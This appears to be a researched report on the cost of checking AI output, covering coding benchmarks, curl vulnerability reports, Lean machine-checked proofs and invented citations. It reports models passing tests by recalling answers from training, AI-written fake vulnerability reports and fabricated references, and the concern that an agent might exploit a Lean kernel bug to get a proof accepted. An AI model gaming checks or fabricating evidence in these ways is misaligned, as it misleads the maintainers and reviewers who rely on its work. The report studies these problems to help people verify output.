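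METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, of which 265 had passed the automated tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to see whether the tests rejected good work. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

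The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although their own projects had once accepted all of them. On average, they rated these changes as about 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections probably concerned details. METR used the 68% as its baseline, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points. Even with it, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

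The maintainers rejected changes that had passed the tests for three main reasons. Some changes were poor code, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others solved the problem but broke something else. A third group didn't properly solve the problem, even though the tests were meant to check for that. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of changes that passed the tests and were accepted barely rose, but many of the failures shifted from failed tests to less serious complaints about code quality.

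The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to models of late 2026. METR found weak signs that the gap was growing, but they nearly disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available at their release. In other work, METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that newer models speed up experienced developers, whom early-2025 models had slowed down. The study of the gap also differed from normal review, because each model had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work in response to comments, and the maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally use. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, and doesn't present the gap as a fundamental limit on what models can do.

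More recent research looks at changes that agents submitted to real projects. In *Merged, Not Measured*, projects accepted 41% of agents' performance fixes and 80% of people's, but the gap may not reflect quality, because many people had accepted their own changes. Someone other than the author accepted 39% of the agents' changes and 35% of the people's. A rejection doesn't always mean the code was bad, either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected agent changes showed a clear failure by the agent. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes another analysis, in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the change, from duplicates, or from failed builds and tests.

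*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 accepted changes for 90 days. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the five agents differed more from one another than agents did from people. Like much of the research in this area, it uses a 2025 collection of agents' changes, so it can't show how well the agents of late 2026 write code. The METR study still gives good reason to treat a test score as an upper estimate of how much of a model's code a project would accept unchanged.

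### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also reject good work. This seemed rare in METR's study, where the maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid change for only one of 27 problems. OpenAI found it far more often when it looked at the problems that models kept failing.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of about 82 of the 138 (59.4%), which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI had created the benchmark in 2024 to remove such flaws, with three experts reviewing each of 1,699 candidate problems.

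In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned. A model could fix the problem correctly and still fail because it had chosen another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the problem description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

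OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't specify. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Its code passed the tests, but this was poor evidence that the model could solve a problem it had never seen.

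OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement. Five engineers also reviewed each one separately. The agent-assisted review marked 200 tasks as broken, and the engineers marked 249. The two reviews differed most over tests that were weak enough for an incomplete solution to pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review.

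The best models' score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least a tenth of all the tasks must be both broken and marked as solved. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Five engineers reviewed each of 286 tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews, so checking tests that run in minutes took a great deal of expert time. That effort is easier to justify for a benchmark, which developers use repeatedly, than for tests that will grade a single change.

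### The curl bug bounty

A test returns a result in seconds, but a person has to judge some claims about code. From April 2019, the curl project paid rewards, called bug bounties, for reports of genuine security vulnerabilities, spending more than $100,000 on 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. Stenberg (2025) explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that assessing a report takes from hours to several days and usually involves several of the seven people on the security team.

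Language models made it possible to write a convincing vulnerability report in moments. If a report costs a dollar to produce and a successful one earns a $1,150 bounty, sending reports is profitable as long as more than one in 1,150 succeeds. Maintainers have to assess all of them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines a typical fake, which described a function that didn't exist, a crash that didn't happen and an invented session with a debugging tool. The project asked people to declare their use of AI, banned offenders and shamed them in public, but fake reports kept arriving. It ended the bounty on January 31, 2026.

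The fakes then almost disappeared, but the number of reports went up. According to Stenberg's post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), by April reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and nearly all involved AI. The share that described a confirmed vulnerability was back to about 15 or 16%, its level before the flood of fakes. Ending the rewards removed a reason to send junk, but AI tools were improving at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

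Better reports made the maintainers' work harder in one respect, because they take longer to assess than obvious nonsense. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that they are typically accurate but hundreds of lines long. Many now include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault. A maintainer can run it to confirm that something goes wrong, but this doesn't settle whether the fault is a security vulnerability, which depends on how people use curl and what an attacker could gain. AI models are still bad at judging this, and Stenberg adds that the people who send in reports are too.

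In a November 2026 scan, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for security flaws, sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was backwards, so following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The scanner had therefore found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, but only five were vulnerabilities. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which somewhat lowered the number they confirmed.

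Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast Security sells security products, and the half hour is an assumption, but curl's maintainers spend hours or days on a report.

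The curl team has had to limit how much it checks. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July, a pause it announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). The pause went well, according to *What the bliss taught us* (2026), but by October about ten reports a day were arriving during the worst stretch. Stenberg's (2026) *Daniel's week* email of October 24 adds that AI-assisted code changes had also risen steeply, so the project now limits each contributor to two open at once. Since October 26, it has handled less serious vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders can help. Stenberg (2026) concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this spreads the work without reducing it, and that it gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix.

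### Agents that check their own steps

An agent can also do some checking while it works, before its code reaches a maintainer. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, having an agent's own model check every step raised the cost three- to fourfold but barely changed the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved. That share fell from 75.5% to 75.3% with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

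The researchers had more success with checking only a few steps closely. They trained a small model to score each action the agent proposes, such as editing a file or running a command. The agent goes ahead if the score is high; otherwise it proposes alternatives, and the small model picks the best. The agent had to propose alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps. With this method, MiniMax-M2.7 solved 77.2% of the problems at 1.09 times the original cost, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times.

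With MiniMax-M2.7, spending 9% more solved 1.73 more problems per hundred, so each extra solution cost about as much as five unchecked runs. The gains are small compared with the variation between repeated runs, which was around a point, and the cost figures leave out the cost of running the small model. This is also the benchmark in which OpenAI found so many faulty tests.

Another result from the paper shows how much a better checker could add. The researchers ran MiniMax-M2.7 three times on each problem. With a perfect judge to pick a successful run whenever there was one, the model would have solved 82.2% of the problems. When the model itself chose among three runs, it solved 75.9%, barely more than with a single run. It could often produce a solution that passed the hidden tests, but it couldn't reliably identify that solution without them.

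## What does a machine-checked proof leave for people to check?

Unlike a test, a mathematical proof can cover every input at once, and it can settle questions in pure mathematics that no amount of testing could. An expert may need months to check a difficult proof by reading it, while a proof assistant usually takes seconds or hours to check one written in a formal language. AI models now write such formal proofs for research-level results. But the proof assistant checks only the formal text, so people still have to check whether that text matches the claim they care about.

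### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, the proof assistant behind much of the recent AI mathematics, uses one language for both statements and proofs. Here is a small theorem, that if *p* and *q* are both true, then *q* and *p* are both true:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line is the statement, which introduces two propositions, *p* and *q*, and a hypothesis, *h*, that both are true (∧ means "and"). The conclusion comes after the last single colon. The second line is the proof. `h.2` is the second half of the hypothesis, which proves *q*, and `h.1` is the first half, which proves *p*. The angle brackets join them into a proof of "*q* and *p*".

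To check the proof, Lean works out what each piece proves and compares this with what the statement requires in that position. The first part of the conclusion is *q*, and `h.2` proves *q*, so it fits. If the proof had used `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` instead, Lean would have rejected it, because `h.1` proves *p* where a proof of *q* is required. Lean checks longer proofs the same way, with many more pieces and more rules for combining them.

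People rarely write long proofs out like this. They use tactics, which are commands that search for the missing pieces, or they ask an AI model to write the proof. Either way, Lean's kernel, a small program, checks the finished proof against a fixed set of rules. The search can be as complicated and unreliable as anyone likes, because the kernel rejects its mistakes (MIT lecture notes, 2026). The formal proof is a certificate, like the list of 300 mutual friends on Facebook.

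Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that one new checker takes only about 100 seconds to check Mathlib, a mathematics library with 2.5 million lines of Lean.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel would also accept this theorem:

```
theorem surprise (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : n = 7 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

`Nat` is Lean's name for the natural numbers: 0, 1, 2 and so on. The theorem is that every natural number below zero equals 7. Its proof uses a library result that no natural number is below zero. This contradicts the hypothesis, and in logic anything follows from a contradiction. The theorem is true but useless, because no number satisfies the hypothesis. The impossible hypothesis is easy to see here, but in a research project one might follow from dozens of definitions spread over several files.

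Definitions can also change the meaning of a statement. Lean's `sInf` returns the smallest number in a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. An author who writes "let *n* be the smallest number with this property" assumes that such a number exists, but the Lean version has a value even if none does. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, used this to write a Lean theorem about a number that doesn't exist. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a rule of inference that at first lacked two conditions from the textbook. Lean accepted the rule even though it allowed invalid arguments.

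Mistakes that make a theorem's formal statement false are easier to catch. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers solve *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that also allows zero, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement but won't accept any proof of it, because it is false. A finished proof is therefore good evidence that the author didn't write a false statement by accident, but it is no evidence that the statement is strong enough.

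### Validity, fidelity and significance

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, distinguish three layers that people tend to conflate when they call a proof verified. Validity is whether each step follows from the earlier ones, which the kernel checks. Fidelity is whether the formal statement, with all the definitions behind it, means what the informal claim meant. Significance is whether the result is new and important, which referees and the wider field judge over time. They argue that only validity can be left to a machine, and that fidelity becomes the bottleneck once checking validity takes almost no effort.

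Their main evidence is a set of ten results that OpenAI published on August 1, 2026, each with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI put the statements in twelve separate files so that people could read them without the proofs. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, so someone checking whether the Lean statements match the intended results has to read only about 1/380 as much text as the proofs contain.

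Those 55.6 kilobytes are still hard to check. They contain 218 definitions that OpenAI's system wrote to support 38 theorem statements. Many people have examined the definitions in Mathlib, but nobody outside OpenAI had examined these, and an expert has to compare each one with its standard meaning. One statement, about a problem that underlies some modern cryptography, comes with 40 definitions, including its own versions of Turing machines and the class NP. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, although Mathlib still lacks many advanced ones. OpenAI's records list the whole project as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that an AI model did the checking, though it doesn't prove that no person read the statements.

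One of the ten results was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns infinite groups (structures that describe symmetry). Within a day, a critique argued that the groups in the counterexample didn't meet one of the conjecture's conditions. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and other people found an apparent error in the critique, which looked machine-written. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi found no public sign that a qualified specialist had read the 223-line statement and explained what it meant.

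A Lean check should have been enough to settle part of this argument. Kallel and El Louadi note that the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. Unless the proof exploits a bug in Lean, the groups in the formal proof meet the condition. That left open whether the other definitions matched the ones Connes had in mind, which Lean can't check.

Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with OpenAI's counterexample, announced in May, to a conjecture of Paul Erdős about points in the plane. On the day of the announcement, five mathematicians published a shorter version that they had checked themselves, and the field accepted the result within weeks. With only two cases, in different areas of mathematics, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the human checking.

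If the specialists in a field can spare 200 hours a month and auditing one statement takes 40 hours, they can audit only five a month, whether AI models produce six or six thousand. OpenAI put the cost of running its model at under $2,000 per problem in the August release.

### Checking translations

Kallel and El Louadi go further and argue, adapting a 1988 argument by the philosopher James Fetzer, that no program could take over the fidelity check. To check mechanically that a formal statement matches an informal question, a program would need a formal version of the question, and somebody would then have to check that version against the original. The argument shows that nobody can formally prove fidelity. But a language model can compare the statement and the question informally, as a person would, and the argument doesn't settle how reliable that comparison would be.

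*Lean-GAP* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a project to translate the exercises in *Abstract Algebra*, a graduate textbook by Dummit and Foote, into Lean. Software turned the scanned pages into text and AI models turned the text into Lean, with little human help. Checking the translations was "the most time-consuming, technical, and subtle" step. To check a translation, one mathematician rewrites the exercise as a self-contained theorem and prepares the Lean statement, and another compares the two. The team had finished 430 of the 1,966 exercises when they published.

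Lee and colleagues' results also show that Lean accepting a statement is weak evidence that the statement matches the textbook. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which could read Lean's error messages and try again, produced statements that Lean accepted in full for 94% of the exercises. When Claude Opus 4.7 compared Codex's files with the textbook, it rated only 51% as faithful. Lee and colleagues had not calibrated those ratings against expert judgement. Codex was also running GPT-5, a 2025 model, so newer systems may well do better.

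Relying on AI models to check translations has already gone badly wrong once. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with other AI models doing most of the checking for fidelity. Meta's paper reported success on 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy, a Lean user quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, could not find a single one without a fatal error.

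More recent models have caught mistakes that people missed. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated the main theorems of 50 papers by hand and reviewed the translations, then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for mismatches. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. They also found that another seven papers had themselves left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The researchers reviewed and fixed all of these before publication. They also note that FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, had needed 511 such fixes by October 2026.

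*Prove2Me* (2026), a platform where people and AI agents write Lean proofs together, aims to reduce the work of human checking. An AI agent that hasn't seen the original claim translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the result with the original. The back-translation could contain a mistake, but the person doesn't have to start from raw Lean. People check only a core set of definitions, main theorems and milestones. Agents can add as many intermediate steps as they like, because Lean's kernel checks that they prove the core statements.

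### OpenAI's 722 papers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 AI-written papers on 372 mathematical problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the papers cover about 9% of them. Less than 24 hours later, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In a post on Xena, Buzzard attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and says none of the three papers came with Lean code.

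Around 45% of the papers did come with some Lean code. Buzzard thinks that such code can provide strong evidence, but only after somebody has asked four questions about it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes them in full:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

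Buzzard counts 290 theorems in the release that have Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw the code beside the paper could easily assume so. For example, one paper claims a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive but which isn't the conjecture.

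A Lean expert can usually compare the two statements quickly, but not always. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't have. The company Axiom has a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for a classification theorem, because if a definition described the wrong group, a real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. The proof offers less protection against a definition that is too broad.

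Compiling the code can require a more powerful machine than a laptop. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent Buzzard a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard also recommends running AI-generated code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, because the code could in principle delete files.

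Code can compile without proving the theorem. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing step, or add an axiom that assumes what the theorem was supposed to establish. To guard against this with a tool called Comparator, the person checking the proof supplies a trusted copy of the statement and a list of permitted axioms. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, the tool then guarantees that the code proves that same statement, uses no other axioms, and passes the kernel's check. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends Comparator for any proof that might be malicious, which it says includes all AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

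In November Buzzard saw no reason to expect the OpenAI papers to fail these tests, but nobody had yet run them systematically.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Buzzard's question about kernel bugs comes from an incident in July 2026. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, written with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof contained no `sorry` and passed both the official kernel and an independent checker called nanoda.

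De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that a missing check caused the bug. Lean users can define new types of object, and for some complicated definitions the kernel builds a helper type. If the helper type didn't use one of the original inputs, that input was dropped before the kernel had checked it. Someone could put a malformed expression there and use it to prove `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Since anything follows from a contradiction, as in the example with numbers below zero, they could then "prove" any statement.

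Nanoda made the check that the kernel missed, but the disproof still passed an older version of Nanoda that had an unrelated bug. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in the kernel. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it, and Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blames the kernel's design. Other proof assistants, including Isabelle, which Paulson helped create, keep the kernel to a few basic principles and build complicated types out of them, so a mistake in building those types can't lead to a contradiction. Paulson also doubts the value of independent checkers, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported several. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI system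 to search the Lean kernel for other mistakes, and nanoda caught every one the system found. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, but they show that a second checker can help. The Collatz disproof needed a separate bug in each program.

Lean's developers have since added more checkers, and from version 4.35.0, released in October, a single command can recheck a proof with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote the program and the proof, supervised by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The guarantee still depends on the consistency of standard set theory, on the official kernel that checked the proof, and on the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into the language Rust and then proved that the translation follows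 the same checking procedure.

Some people worry that an AI agent might exploit a kernel bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner still considers this concern theoretical in *Riemann con leche* (2026), having not seen an agent try it without being asked. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

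The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that their solutions can "blow up", reaching infinite speeds in a finite time. It released a written proof and a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues object that the two proofs differ, so the Lean version can't show that the written one is right. They accept that the Lean version proves the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

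Lean can accept the formal version of a proof even when the original is wrong. In one example, ChatGPT was given a faulty proof that the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and was asked to write the argument in Lean. The proof relied on the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but ChatGPT used the correct one, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. An AI system that keeps revising a proof until Lean accepts it doesn't have to preserve the original reasoning, and has to change that reasoning if it is wrong.

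Bastounis and colleagues found two such differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first *m* derivatives using the first *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. The Lean version of an estimate involving pressure has a different formula, derived by a different argument. ChatGPT took about three minutes to report each mismatch, but Bastounis and colleagues describe the manual checking as "delicate and highly time consuming".

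One reply is that a theorem needs only one valid proof. OpenAI describes its Lean code as a formalisation of the paper's *results*, which doesn't require the code to follow the paper's argument. Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, had argued in June that once a proof is in Lean, people need to judge only whether the formal theorem is the intended one. *Prove2Me* applies the same principle by letting agents add intermediate steps that nobody reads.

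That reply is right about the main theorem. OpenAI's formal theorem is proved, so someone who only wants to know whether solutions can blow up doesn't need to care whether a lemma uses four extra derivatives or five. But the written proof still needs referees, because a mathematician who wants to use the paper's version of that lemma elsewhere can't rely on Lean for it, and someone who reads the paper to learn *why* solutions blow up is relying on an argument that Lean hasn't fully checked.

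Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Such a program would sometimes have to determine whether a phrase like "the smallest number with this property" refers to anything, which in general is even harder than the halting problem. A cautious translator could decline to translate the phrase until the author proves that the number exists. Like Wentworth's halting argument, the theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how often a good translator would get ordinary mathematics wrong.

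### Proof as a social process

In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected to attempts to prove computer programs correct, arguing that mechanical checking misses what makes mathematics trustworthy. As Kallel and El Louadi summarise the argument, mathematicians come to trust a theorem because many people read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it. Formal proofs about programs don't go through this process because they are so long and tedious that nobody reads them.

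Readers catch some errors. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI exercise in which one proof attempt at first looked likely to be correct, until criticism from experts and others led to a reassessment. But for eleven years readers missed the error in Kempe's proof about colouring maps. A kernel checks every step, so it is now the better checker of validity. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were wrong to treat mechanical proof as futile, but right that a proof nobody has read gives no reason to believe the theorem. The second conclusion seems too strong, because a mathematician who has read a short formal statement, and knows that several independent kernels accept its proof, has good reason to believe the theorem without reading the proof.

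The objection is more persuasive about fidelity. Someone who reads a proof line by line has to understand the objects in it, and will often notice if the statement is odd. When a kernel checks the proof instead, nobody examines the statement unless they set out to do so.

Reading a proof also helps mathematicians understand the subject. Bastounis and colleagues quote a September 2026 declaration, initiated by 25 Fields medalists, that describes solving problems as only "a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A proof millions of lines long in Lean can establish that a theorem is true without giving anyone an idea they could use on another problem.

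In October, some AI enthusiasts called for formalising all of mathematics as quickly as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, the formal-proof specialists Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic to the goal and generally optimistic about AI, but they warn that a rushed effort would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely waste resources. Mathematicians build new theorems on old ones, so a wrong definition in a shared library could change the meaning of everything that depends on it, and Lean would still accept the proofs.

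## What does it cost to check a citation or a published fact?

Most factual claims have no formal statement for a program like Lean to check. Writers usually support them by citing a source, and a reader can check them by finding the source and reading it. There are four things to find out, and each usually takes longer than the one before:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Are its details right, such as the authors, the year and the link?
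3. Does it say what the writer claims it says?
4. Is it reliable on that point?

A program can look up a cited title in a database and compare the citation's details with the record. Language models can check whether a passage supports a claim, but different models often give different answers. Deciding whether the source is right usually takes someone who knows the field.

*ScientistCrew* (2026), which describes a team of AI agents that write and check papers, gives a small example from a paper written by an earlier version of the system. All nine of the paper's references exist, so looking up their titles would not have revealed the errors in three of them. The reference for the software library scikit-learn had the year 2018 instead of 2011. Two other sources didn't support what the paper claimed. It credited a survey with a way of grouping the field that the survey doesn't use, and it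 said a method called MentorNet selects the training examples with the smallest errors, when the method actually learns how much weight to give each example.

### A report with 40 references

Suppose a model writes a report with 40 references, each supporting one claim, and a person checks them by hand. The times below are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

| Step | Assumed minutes per reference | Time for 40 references |
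|---|---|---|
| Find the source | 1 | 40 minutes |
| Compare its details | 2 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Find and read the relevant passage | 15 | 10 hours |
| Judge whether the source is reliable on the point | 45 | 30 hours |
| All four | 63 | 42 hours |

The totals assume that every reference passes, because a checker can stop at the first failure. The work in the last row varies most, from perhaps a minute for an official statistic to perhaps weeks for a disputed experiment.

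If a program finds the sources and compares their details in five minutes, leaving two doubtful references that take the person ten minutes each, this step takes 25 minutes instead of two hours. The whole job still takes 40 hours and 25 minutes. Even a reader who trusted every source that turned out to be real would need more than ten hours. Someone with only an afternoon could do a spot check, which means fully checking a few references chosen at random.

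### Looking up a title

The easiest thing to check about a citation is whether the cited work exists, but even that isn't quite automatic. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. Their program matched 95.1% of the references to a database of published work on the first attempt. Many of the others were real too but didn't match, usually because the source wasn't an academic work or the software had misread its title. A language model filtered out the non-academic sources and extracted the titles again, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. That still left roughly 1.7 million references to search for on Google Scholar.

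Even after that search, the researchers couldn't tell whether a model had invented any particular reference. Some references had failed to match long before chatbots existed, so the researchers treated the earlier failure rate as normal and counted only the rise above it. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trends up to August continued to the end of the year. In August the rate was below 0.4% in three collections and 1.91% in SSRN, a collection of mostly social science papers.

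Because of false alarms, accusing anyone of inventing a reference takes a lot of checking. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), researchers checked 464 possible invented references in computing education papers by hand and confirmed only 30, although they were deliberately cautious. One of the 30 had a real paper's title and venue but listed none of its authors. Zhao and colleagues' method, which checks only titles, would have counted it as real. Published counts of invented references therefore depend on how many details must be wrong before researchers call a reference invented.

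Links and identifiers need their own check. *MuninAI* (2026) cites a study of references across 931 papers in which the DOI, a code that should lead to the document, was wrong more often than any other detail.

### Invented sources in scientific papers

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) reports an audit of nearly 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. A reference counted as fabricated only if its title appeared in none of four databases. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

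These are probably underestimates. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references over about three years, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimate that 8,140 were added to papers in the same archive in August 2025 alone. The difference may be partly because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed number, which identifies an article in the main medical database, and excluded the other 23%. An invented article has no PubMed number of its own, so many of the fabricated references may have been among those they excluded.

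Expert review doesn't reliably catch invented sources. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 invented citations that the company GPTZero found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examines all the 2024 and 2025 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language processing. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that didn't exist, and half of those were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences. ACL then found over 100 more such papers among those it had accepted for 2026, even though its reviewers had already caught many others.

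Journals fail to remove most invented references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

### Invented sources in court filings

The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of legal decisions in cases where AI produced fake citations or other false material. It had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most of the cases in the database involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate British count reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

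The number of recorded cases is now falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth. At that pace the fourth quarter would end with about 200, though late additions could raise the figure. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts. However, the database can include only cases where somebody noticed the error, and citations of invented cases are the easiest errors to notice.

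The non-profit Free Law Project's Citation Lookup tool lets anyone look up a case for free. Developers can use a related service to check every citation in a brief against more than 18 million citations. Hicks, writing for the project, notes that the tool doesn't check whether a case supports the point a lawyer cites it for, which "still takes a careful read".

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, shows how much a lookup can miss, because it lists invented cases separately from misrepresented ones. In the best-known case, Mata v. Avianca, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm in 2023 over a brief written with ChatGPT. The database lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases for Mata. For Coomer v. Lindell, from 2025, it lists four invented cases, two false quotations and five misrepresented cases. A lookup would have caught the invented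 cases but not the misrepresentations, which were more than a third of the errors in Mata and nearly half in Coomer.

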